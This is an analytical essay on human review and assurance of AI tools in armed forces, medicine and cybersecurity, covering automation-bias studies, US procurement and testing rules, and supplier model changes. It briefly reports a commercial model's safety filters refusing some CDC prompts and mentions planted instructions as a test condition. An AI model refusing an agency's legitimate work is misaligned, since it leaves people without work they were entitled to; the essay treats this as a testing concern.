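Military staff may distrust a machine's advice, at least when lives are at stake. *Black Box Warfare*, a study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, used a replica of a real system for recommending targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest where a strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

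Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study measured willingness to approve a strike, whereas the Pakistani trial measured the effect of known errors. People who are reluctant to approve can still miss errors in what they approve. Fear of killing civilians is also a strong reason for caution, and a clerk checking a fuel table has no comparable reason.

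*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in straightforward situations where people trusted their own eyes. This fits the idea that independent information protects a reviewer from the machine's mistakes, though a person who ignores the labels also gets no benefit from them.

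In medicine, doubting a language model can lead doctors to miss a correct diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in late 2023 that tested whether a language model improved doctors' reasoning. *Tool to Teammate*, a later study of how doctors and models can work together, notes that, surprisingly, doctors using the model did significantly worse than the model alone. The doctors had a better answer available but often failed to get it or use it. One proposed explanation is that they were inexperienced at writing prompts, so distrust may account for only part of the gap.

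The West Point study probably overstates the same problem. Kahn and colleagues classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds, or 229 of 516, as rejections of correct advice. But 516 is about the number of all the easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the total seems to include rounds where the cadet already agreed with it. The AI was right in about half of these rounds, or 258, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, many cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues themselves call the figure a proxy that can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

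### Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces met these problems in air defence long before language models. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis. Both can identify and engage aircraft with a great deal of automation. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer's description of Patriot as having "automated operations" that a human can override.

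During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The units made 11 launches in all, according to Breaking Defense. The crews could override the system but lacked the training to know when they should. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that automation in the hands of a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automatic settings.

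According to CSET's summary of the report, organisations can use the same technology differently, and their doctrine, training and certification can either build in over-reliance or reduce it. The summary also states that accidents remain possible even when an organisation's efforts succeed.

The best-known Aegis accident, in which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is less useful as evidence because scholars disagree about what went wrong. The Stanley Center, a policy organisation, says the system wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training based on the first account would teach crews to be more sceptical of machines, while training based on the second would teach them to be less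 so, which makes the case a poor basis for a course until the facts are settled.

Reviewing text is easier than operating Patriot in some ways and harder in others. A Patriot crew had to judge one label on one aircraft, perhaps within seconds. Someone checking a medical summary or a supply plan usually has minutes or hours and can open the source. But a summary contains dozens of claims, and the error may be an omission. A Patriot crew also learned within hours that it had hit a friendly aircraft, whereas a doctor may never hear that a veteran lost his benefits because of a note she signed. Without that feedback, reviewers can go on missing the same kind of error for years.

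### Which remedies work

The strongest evidence is for warning reviewers about specific outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training each evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

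The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had inserted the errors, and other models could probably recognise many of them. In ordinary use, four models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. The light beside the wrong answer would then be green, and a doctor who had learned to trust the light might check less carefully than before. A hospital should therefore count how often recommendations marked green are wrong.

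A general statement of reliability can help if it is true. West Point cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, against 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The label had no connection with whether the advice was right in the experiment, although trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in real life. A supplier's exaggerated accuracy figure could likewise lead a headquarters to trust a system more than it should. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several changes to an interface, reports that showing the AI's confidence helped people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though they still showed some tendency to follow wrong advice.

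The evidence on showing sources and explanations is mixed. In the Israeli study, more detail made people as willing to act on the system's advice as on a human's, which removes unjustified distrust but isn't evidence that they caught more errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found that the most effective designs push people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Putting the sentence from the medical record next to each dose is therefore probably better than having the model explain why the dose is correct, though neither would reveal a drug that the summary left out.

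Forming a judgment before seeing the machine's answer should help reviewers notice omissions. The aircraft experiments can't show whether it does, because every participant had to answer first. Some still abandoned correct answers after seeing the machine's. A unit that keeps both answers can count how often reviewers changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the machine's answer, and how often they did the reverse. The method requires doing part of the work twice, which is reasonable for a casualty's priority or a total fuel requirement but impractical for a 50-sentence clinical note.

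Planted errors give reviewers a reason to stay alert. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. In the invented example, adding 25 planted errors to every 1,000 of the better model's drafts would bring the share with an error back to about 5 per cent. If that also restored the 60 per cent catch rate, ten real errors would get through instead of 20. Reviewers would also miss ten of the planted errors, so the software would have to remove all 25 before the drafts were passed on. A fake allergy left in a patient's record would be worse than no test, so hospitals would do better to plant errors in practice copies.

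None of the experiments described here tested planting errors or rotating reviewers. Rotation makes sense for long shifts watching alerts, because attention fades, but less sense for clinical notes, because the doctor who held the appointment is the only reviewer who remembers it. Each handover can also lose information, such as an analyst's hunch about a computer that was behaving oddly.

Training alone isn't enough, since the Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of it and still followed bad advice. The study had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented worse results. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction could backfire by making wary novices overconfident. A better course would probably have students work through cases from their own job in which the tool is wrong, then show them what they missed. Lauren Kahn co-wrote the nine-country survey, the West Point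 study and the Georgetown report, so work by other teams on how training affects military users would be especially valuable.

### Losing the skill to check

The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that giving a person no job except approving a machine's actions is a design failure, because nobody can concentrate while doing mostly nothing, and operators gradually lose the skill they need to supervise. The argument is strongest for agents that act continuously. It applies less to a doctor who uses an AI scribe, because she still examines patients all day, though she may get worse at writing notes that other doctors can use.

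Armed forces have particular difficulty catching a model's mistakes because people change posts every few years. When a sergeant who once worked out fuel requirements by hand leaves, the unit still has a human reviewer, but the new one has only ever approved the model's figures.

One remedy is to have reviewers do a small share of cases from scratch. Someone who handles 200 summaries a shift could write two of them without the model, which would take 40 minutes at 20 minutes each. Writing them would keep the skill in use, and comparing them with the model's versions would provide an independent check on the model. Banstola and colleagues suggest a similar approach for security work, with outside analysts redoing some of the tickets.

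### Where review has the best chance

Time, visibility and reversibility vary more between tasks than between the three fields.

| Task | Time to review | Can the reviewer see an error? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | Minutes | Inventions often, omissions only from memory or a recording | Easily before signing, later only if somebody notices |
| Casualty's priority | Seconds or minutes | Only by examining the casualty again | Until the casualty deteriorates or the helicopter leaves |
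| Closing a security alert | Seconds to minutes, because there are so many | Only by looking at the underlying data | The alert can be reopened, but stolen data can't be recovered |
| Disconnecting a computer | Seconds during a fast attack | Soon afterwards, when the user complains | Usually, though not the work lost meanwhile |
| Supply plan | Hours or days | If the plan states its assumptions | Mostly, until the convoys leave |

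Human review before action is most promising for supply plans, since staff usually have time and can change a plan easily. It is also reasonable for clinical notes if doctors sign them straight after the appointment, while they still remember what the patient said. In a fast cyber-attack, auditing pre-approved actions afterwards is more realistic. Triage is the hardest case, because a proper check repeats the medic's work and an audit comes too late for the casualty. A tool that reminds the medic to check someone again may therefore be safer than one that proposes the whole order of evacuation.

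In the medical study *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through 12 urgent cases, three without AI support, three with an AI display of the patient's information, and six with the display plus a recommendation. The simulated AI was right 75 per cent of the time. A similar study with combat medics and battlefield injuries could show whether medics catch more errors when the software organises the facts without recommending a choice.

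### Who answers for an error the reviewer couldn't catch

Suppose a lieutenant approves a fuel plan that rests on a wrong assumption, and the vehicles stop on the third day. He should be held responsible for not questioning the assumption if the plan stated it and he had an afternoon to read it. But if the software did not show the assumption and his commander gave him ten minutes to review five plans, he had no realistic chance of finding it, even though his signature would look the same.

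In the second case, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who arranged the work. The commander set the deadline, the supplier designed the software in a form that hid its assumptions, and the buyer accepted it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin similarly argue that if an armed force's procedures instruct its people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error is caused by a decision high in the organisation rather than by an operator's automation bias.

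Proposals for military AI are similar, though they mostly concern weapons. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank memo, calls for meaningful human accountability and thorough training for operators and commanders. Sowemimo (2026), writing about AI-assisted targeting, proposes dividing liability among those involved and setting a minimum level of human verification.

When responsibility is divided, people may check less carefully because they think someone else will answer for the result. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, lists this diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of uncritical acceptance. An armed force can limit the problem by deciding who answers for what before the tool goes into use. One officer would answer for the number of outputs each reviewer has to handle, another for accepting the tool's known error rate, and the reviewer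 for the checks he or she had time to make.

The sign-off could record those checks. When approving a medical summary, the nurse could also state that she had compared the allergies and doses with the full record but hadn't checked past operations. The surgeon would then know what still needed checking, and an investigator could judge the nurse by the work she claimed to have done.

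## How does military assurance differ from civilian enterprise practice?

Assurance is the evidence and procedures that justify relying on a system for a stated use. Armed forces and civilian organisations often buy the same language models from the same suppliers, but they are subject to different rules, and people harmed by their mistakes have different remedies.

| Stage | Company | American civilian hospital | American armed forces |
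|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the use | A manager who wants the tool | Clinical leaders | A unit or programme office, though one order can extend a tool to three million people |
| Buying | Commercial contract | Commercial contract with health-privacy terms | Federal purchasing rules, with exemptions for national security |
| Security approval | The company's own standards | Legal security rules for patient data | A formal authorisation to operate |
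| Testing | Mostly the company's choice | Mostly the hospital's choice, unless the software is a medical device | Federal minimum practices for some uses, Pentagon policy for others |
| Fielding | Offices with a reliable connection | Wards and clinics | The same, plus ships, tents and networks cut off from the internet |
| Monitoring | Company and supplier | Hospital quality staff and supplier | Military staff, often without the supplier on secret networks |
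| Reporting harm | Complaints to the company or supplier | Patient-safety reports, and regulators for devices | Patient-safety reports for medicine, usually the chain of command for the rest |
| Compensation | Customers can sue | Patients can sue | Serving members mostly can't sue the government |

### What an authorisation to operate covers

Before software runs on a Pentagon network, a senior official has to sign an authorisation to operate, a formal decision that the system's security risk is acceptable. Staff first rate how much damage would follow if the system's data were leaked or altered, or if the system stopped working. They choose protections to match, such as encryption, log-ins and activity records, and assessors check that they work. The official then weighs the remaining weaknesses and signs, refuses, or signs with conditions.

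Security authorisation does not require anyone to test whether the model's answers are correct. Security staff assess "integrity", which to them means that nobody has altered the data without permission. A chatbot that doubled every painkiller dose could still receive authorisation if it ran on an encrypted server and only doctors with the right log-in could use it.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, is the main rulebook for AI in federal agencies and comes from OMB, the White House's budget office. Under it, one official's decision to accept the risk of an AI use is separate from another's decision to authorise the information system, and neither replaces the other. A sensible agency would have the risk accepted by someone who knows the work and the system authorised by someone who knows the network.

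Security approval doesn't settle every question of privacy. DeLaCerda, in *Large Language Models*, an article for Air Force lawyers, warns that a model approved for controlled unclassified information may still expose one user's prompts to another, for example if a developer trains the model on them. The prosecutor and defence lawyer in a military case may work on the same network, as may a patient's doctor and commander. DeLaCerda proposes limiting each user's access to what they need to know, and cites CalibrateAI, an Army contracting tool that has such controls.

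### Which uses the federal rules cover

OMB reserves its strictest safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Human oversight doesn't take a tool out of this category, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards just because a doctor signs the note. It can still argue that the output isn't a *principal* basis for the decision, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. VA put its scribe in the category but left out the chatbots that staff used for similar notes.

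Some uses count as high-impact unless the agency explains in writing why they aren't. According to AGORA's copy of the memorandum (2025), these uses include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, as well as active defence measures that could cause significant injury.

For a high-impact use, the agency has to test the tool before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency then has to monitor the tool, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to appeal to a human. If a supplier refuses to share its code, the agency must still test the tool, which it can do by putting questions to the model and examining the answers.

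Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The White House's list of memoranda, which ran to late June 2026, showed no replacement for M-25-21.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The six-week trial of the military's AI scribe would probably have qualified, but the worldwide rollout is too large. Saniah Fatemi, who managed the rollout, told DVIDS that it followed OMB's instruction to speed up AI adoption and the Pentagon's AI strategy. OMB's safeguards are in the same memorandum as that instruction. DVIDS's account mentions neither a high-impact classification nor an impact assessment.

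OMB's rules do not apply to national security systems, which include much military software. NIST's *national security system*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the legal definition. The definition covers systems that are critical to military missions, but not routine business applications such as logistics. It also covers any system that the government protects as classified, whatever the system does.

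When a supply officer uses a chatbot on an unclassified network to decide which lorries to repair first, OMB's rules apply because this is routine logistics. They don't apply if he uses the same chatbot on a secret network to plan fuel for an attack, although a mistake there could do far more harm. The Pentagon's plan to put the newest models on its secret and top-secret networks will therefore move many uses outside these safeguards. The rules probably still cover a military hospital in the US, since its records are neither secret nor part of a weapon, but they almost certainly don't cover a tool that defends a command network.

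Even where the rules apply, the Pentagon's use of AI is less visible to outsiders than that of other agencies. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but the Pentagon is exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempted the Pentagon from certifying its use of common commercial AI products.

M-25-21 contains no such exemption for waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must review the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers, as far as the law allows, or state that it has none. Anyone trying to find out how the Pentagon treats its medical AI can ask for that summary.

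### Buying the tool

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes a companion memorandum, M-25-22, which applies to requests for bids issued after 1 October 2025. Agencies should establish early whether they are buying high-impact AI. An agency that does so can include in the contract the right to test the AI and publish the results. Reddy's study of AI scribes shows why these rights matter, because its contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting results for individual vendors.

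National security purchases are exempt from the buying rules too. Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) adds that the rules exclude AI that a contractor uses only incidentally. If a haulage firm chooses to use a chatbot to schedule Army deliveries, the Army may never learn that the firm used a language model.

The government has been more specific about political bias. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance with those principles in their rules for buying language models, and to give users a way to report outputs that breach them. An agency could, with little extra effort, use the same channel to collect reports of invented doses and stock figures.

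### Rules for weapons and for patients

For national security systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy and its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version of the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it offers little guidance on decision support and doesn't cover an AI scribe, an alert-sorting agent or a fuel planner.

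Military medicine has more law to follow. HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, applies to military hospitals but lets them give commanders health information needed for a mission, such as whether a pilot is fit to fly. Civilian employers have no comparable right, so an overly detailed AI note is riskier for a soldier than for an office worker. Patients in the military trial said their conversations went into far more detail, according to DVIDS. An AI scribe may record a remark about drinking or a failing marriage that a doctor would have left out. The doctor reviewing the note has to catch true statements that don't belong in the record as well as false ones.

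The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software mainly through the companies that make it, so a supplier has much the same duties whether it sells to a naval hospital or a civilian one. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, on conditions that include the clinician being able to independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

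Software that only drafts notes generally isn't a medical device under FDA rules. The exemption for software whose reasoning clinicians can check fits a battlefield triage tool badly, because a medic with a dozen casualties can't stop to study the reasons for a ranking. If the tool passed FDA review as a device, the medic would have some evidence that it works, though probably only in civilian emergencies.

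### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act classes software that sorts emergency patients as high-risk, which brings duties for the supplier and the hospital that uses it. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could use the same software without those duties. If the army lent the software to civilian doctors after an earthquake, the Act would apply to that use. Selling a commercial chatbot to an army doesn't exempt the supplier from the Act either, because the chatbot still has civilian users.

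British policy is broader than the Pentagon's weapons directive. The defence ministry's JSP 936, published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, including support work, so it applies to AI that plans fuel supplies as well as to AI in drones. It makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. But because JSP 936 is internal policy, its effect depends on whether senior officers insist on compliance when a project is late.

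### The Pentagon's case for speed

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, one of three AI memoranda of that date (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). The strategy describes military AI as a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports a similar argument from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the Pentagon has historically used too little AI.

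Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. CDAO must also measure how quickly projects deploy, and it must rank many of them by speed and impact. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Hegseth didn't name error rates as a measure, although "mission impact" could include them. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute.

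The strategy's instruction on testing is ambiguous. Officials are to "eliminate blockers" to a list of items that includes authorisations to operate and "test and evaluation". This could mean clearing obstacles so that testers can work faster, or treating tests as obstacles. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. Hegseth also told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. That guidance would include the responsible-AI policy that OMB refers agencies to for national security systems.

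The case for speed is right about some tools. People make mistakes too, and a month spent testing a good tool is another month of the old mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that a tool is better than present practice, $b$ the benefit of using it for a month if it is, and $h$ the harm if it isn't. Suppose a month of testing would reveal which is true. Deploying at once is better than waiting if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h$$

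If there is an 80 per cent chance that the tool is better, immediate deployment makes sense as long as the possible harm is less than four times the benefit. A program that summarises meetings easily meets this condition. One that suggests drug doses probably doesn't, because a month of use might save doctors some time but could also kill a patient.

A race with China increases the benefit of some tools, such as those that help defenders keep up with automated attacks, but does little to make an AI scribe more urgent. The comparison also holds only if the Pentagon would withdraw a bad tool after a month. Withdrawal is harder once staff depend on the tool, and it doesn't remove errors already in patients' records.

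The best-documented criticism of the case for speed comes from the inspector general of VA, a civilian department under the same pressure. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that VA's AI leaders put rapid access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical". The inspectors found that VA's efforts to reduce bureaucratic oversight, which were consistent with OMB's memorandum, may have introduced more vulnerabilities.

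### How much testing fits into 30 days

Under OMB's rules, a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading calls for a new assessment, and replacing the model may well be such a change. The number of cases needed depends on how rare an error the tester wants to rule out. If $n$ representative cases contain no serious error, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $r$ when

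$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05$$

Ruling out a serious-error rate above 1 per cent takes 299 cases with no such error. If an expert spends half an hour on each, that is about 150 hours, or nearly a month's work for one person. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases, or a month's work for nine or ten people. A monthly test is therefore practical for one important tool but not for hundreds of different uses of the same chatbot. Commanders would have to choose which uses to test and limit the others to work where errors do little harm. A private benchmark with automatic marking would reduce the labour.

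The Department of War also wants organisations to accept one another's authorisations to operate more quickly, a practice known as reciprocity. This is reasonable for security, because the same software on the same cloud has much the same weaknesses whether the Army or the Navy uses it. But accuracy doesn't carry over from one task to another, so a model that answers questions about leave correctly may give dangerous answers about drug interactions.

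### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He said a review had found some of its work redundant. The office oversees realistic tests of major weapons and other large programmes, and reports to Congress. It was unlikely to test something as small as a chatbot for recruiters, but it employed people who know how to design a fair test and who don't work for the manager whose product they are testing. The Pentagon needs more of these people as it fields more AI.

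The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a cross-department team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. Buyers could compare products for the first time if the framework required the number of serious errors per thousand uses for every tool, whereas requiring only evidence of compliance might add little except paperwork.

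### Models that run offline

A company's chatbot usually runs in a data centre, where the supplier can repair it within hours. A military unit may have to run its model on a laptop, because its network is classified or the enemy has cut its connection. A laptop can run only a small model, so test results for the large version in the cloud don't apply to it.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested such a set-up for the Brazilian Air Force. Their system answers questions by retrieving passages from technical manuals, without an internet connection. It scores the 20 best-matching passages a second time, more carefully, and gives up to five to the model. They tested it on identifying radars and other electronic equipment, which is intelligence work, but a mechanic or medic could look up a procedure in the same way.

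Four image analysts and three small models answered ten multiple-choice questions. Three of the analysts got all ten right, and the fourth got eight. The best models got eight, which matches only the lowest-scoring analyst, though Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score. With only ten questions, a score of eight is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

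| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Four analysts, average | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, answer only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, with reasons | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, with reasons | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasons | 5 | 7.4 |

Most of the speed advantage disappeared when the model had to give the reasons that reviewers need to check its answers. The two larger models didn't fit in the laptop's graphics memory, so the computer kept moving data back and forth while they generated answers. Llama fitted and was very fast, but only half its answers were right when it gave reasons. A unit with this laptop would have to choose between quick answers it can't check and waiting about two minutes per question for ones it can.

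The analysts didn't use the system in this pilot, so the pilot can't show whether it would help them work faster or better. The researchers plan to test this next.

The Brazilian system also changes after installation. When a user rates an answer badly and adds a comment, the comment becomes an instruction for later answers. Up to 15 such instructions can apply at a time. In the researchers' example, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and the system soon began using them. A mistaken comment about a radar's frequency could also become an instruction, after testing had finished. Someone should approve each new instruction and rerun part of the test if the instruction affects more than layout.

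Offline models have a big advantage for assurance because they change only when somebody changes them, so last month's test results still apply to this month's software. Hegseth's demand for rapid model updates at all echelons trades some of this stability for newer models. Documents on a sealed laptop can become outdated, though, because a revised drug guide reaches it only when someone brings a copy.

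### Wartime conditions and secret results

A civilian hospital can test an AI scribe on last month's appointments because next month's will be similar. An armed force in peacetime has few records of the conditions it cares about most. Suppose a fault appears only when a unit loses its connection mid-task, which happens in one peacetime task in 200. A random sample of 300 tasks has about a 22 per cent chance of containing no such case. In a war, the connection might fail every day. Testers therefore have to create these conditions and report those results separately, because a single average would hide them.

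Qualified people are scarce too. Dantas and colleagues had only four participants because very few people have the training and clearances for the task. A hospital group can find 18 clinicians to write comparison notes, as Reddy's team did, but an armed force may have fewer than 18 people who can judge an answer about one type of radar.

Secrecy also removes many of the people who find faults in civilian software. Thousands of companies may use a commercial chatbot, and researchers can test it and publish what they find. A version connected to secret supply records has few users, and they can't describe its mistakes in public. The armed forces have good reason to hide which units it handles badly, since an enemy could exploit that, but less reason to hide totals, such as four serious errors in 300 cases. Cleared testers from another service or an allied country could check the details, and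 the Pentagon could publish the totals.

### Where the armed forces are better placed

Armed forces already have strict rules about who may see what information. DeLaCerda notes that military staff may process controlled unclassified information only on approved systems, whereas many office workers can paste a customer list into a public chatbot before anyone notices. In 2023 the Navy advised against using commercial language models for any operational purpose, even without sensitive data. Civilian lawyers often have more detailed confidentiality rules than the armed forces. Several of their professional bodies tell them to study how a model handles data before using it, and to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information.

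Commanders can also order people to train, and they can use exercises to practise for failures. In an exercise, a brigade can lose its model, its connection and half its tankers, then count how many vehicles run out of fuel. A company would annoy its customers if it switched off its planning software for a day to run a similar test. Hegseth has ordered budget reviews for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, which may make commanders reluctant to practise without the model.

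The Defense Health Agency's hospitals also share one record system. If the agency labelled AI-drafted notes, it could compare how much doctors correct them in a quiet clinic and in an emergency room, across far more sites than most civilian hospital groups have.

### When a mistake hurts somebody

Health care has the best system of the three fields for reporting errors. VA and the Defense Health Agency have met to update it to track events involving AI, according to TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools*. A supply officer whose model underestimated fuel needs would more likely tell his commander, who may have chosen the tool and may not report the error further. A short reporting form shared by all three fields would let the Pentagon notice when the same model had made the same kind of mistake in a clinic and at a depot.

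A civilian patient harmed by an incorrect clinical note can sue the hospital. Members of the American armed forces generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service, under the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States*. A 2019 law lets them claim compensation for malpractice in military hospitals and clinics, but the Pentagon decides the claims and the courts can't overrule it. The law doesn't cover aid stations in the field. If a model used for triage near the front ranked a wounded soldier too low, she would probably have to rely on disability benefits. She could claim them without proving that anyone was at fault, but her claim wouldn't reveal that the model had failed.

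Lawsuits force hospitals to hand over records and give insurers a reason to ask how a tool was tested, although they are a slow and expensive way to find bad software. An armed force that faces few lawsuits needs stronger testing and reporting to compensate.

### What an assurance file should contain

An assurance file should let an officer who has never seen the tool decide whether to rely on it for a particular job. It should record the exact model, its instructions and the documents it searches, since changing any of these may change the answers. It should also include the authorisation to operate, as evidence of security. The table outlines the rest of the file for one tool in each field.

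| | AI scribe in a military clinic | Network agent that can isolate office laptops | Fuel planner for a brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Drafting notes of adult appointments for the doctor to correct | Isolating a laptop for 15 minutes while an analyst looks | Drafting a three-day estimate for a planner to check |
| Forbidden use | Emergency rooms, until tests there succeed | Any medical, command or supply system | Sending orders to depots |
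| Main test | 300 signed notes compared with recordings | Three months on live alerts without power to act | 50 past exercises with known fuel consumption |
| Errors to count | Serious inventions and omissions, before and after editing | Missed attacks and wrongly isolated laptops | Hidden assumptions and units left short |
| Difficult conditions | Noise, masks, accents and relatives talking | Planted instructions, impossible tasks and a lost connection | Old stock figures, closed roads and destroyed tankers |
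| Who can stop it | The clinic's senior doctor | The duty officer | The brigade's logistics officer |
| Fallback | Typed notes | Fixed rules and analysts | A spreadsheet |

The official who will accept the risk should write down the pass mark before seeing any results, because a disappointing figure is easy to excuse afterwards. The scribe might pass if the 300 signed notes contain no more than three serious errors and are no worse than notes that doctors typed themselves. Someone outside the project should choose the cases and check the marking. The clinic would need patients' consent to keep the recordings until the comparison is finished.

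The network agent needs two limits, one on the attacks it misses and one on the laptops it wrongly isolates, because it could meet either limit by failing badly on the other. Its file should also record when the unit last switched it off for a drill and how well the analysts managed without it.

The fuel planner's file will contain the least evidence at first. Even if all 50 estimates were good, the brigade could rule out only a failure rate above about 6 per cent, so a planner would still have to check every assumption. After each exercise, the logistics officer could add the planned and actual consumption to the file. Estimates from an earlier model should stay in the file under that model's name and not count towards the new model's record.

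## What happens when the supplier changes, restricts or withdraws the model?

A test result depends on the model, its instructions, its documents and the filters around it. A filter is separate software that checks a request or an answer and may block it.

Two products with the same name can have different filters. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, describes two versions of Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, made for national security users, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block anything. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, used the commercial version, which refused some of its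 prompts, a problem that a test of Claude Gov might not have revealed.

Even if an updated model is better on average, more of its errors can get past human reviewers until they learn where it fails. In an invented example, the old model gets 285 of 300 test cases right and the new one gets 291. The new model fixes 12 of the 15 old errors but introduces six others. Reviewers know the old model's weak spots and catch 80 per cent of its errors, so three get through. If they still catch 80 per cent of the familiar errors but only 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, about five of the new model's nine errors get through.

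A deployed model doesn't change by itself. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael warned in a memo that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The California court found it undisputed that deployed models are static and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one. A static model's error rate can still rise if someone edits its instructions, adds a faulty document or gives it a different kind of work.

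### What a buyer can require

A contract can name the exact model version and require the supplier to keep it available for a year, for example. During that time the buyer goes without improvements, including better resistance to prompt injection. The contract can also require notice of any change. Thirty days' notice is barely enough, because one expert needs about a month to rule out a serious-error rate above 1 per cent for just one of the model's uses.

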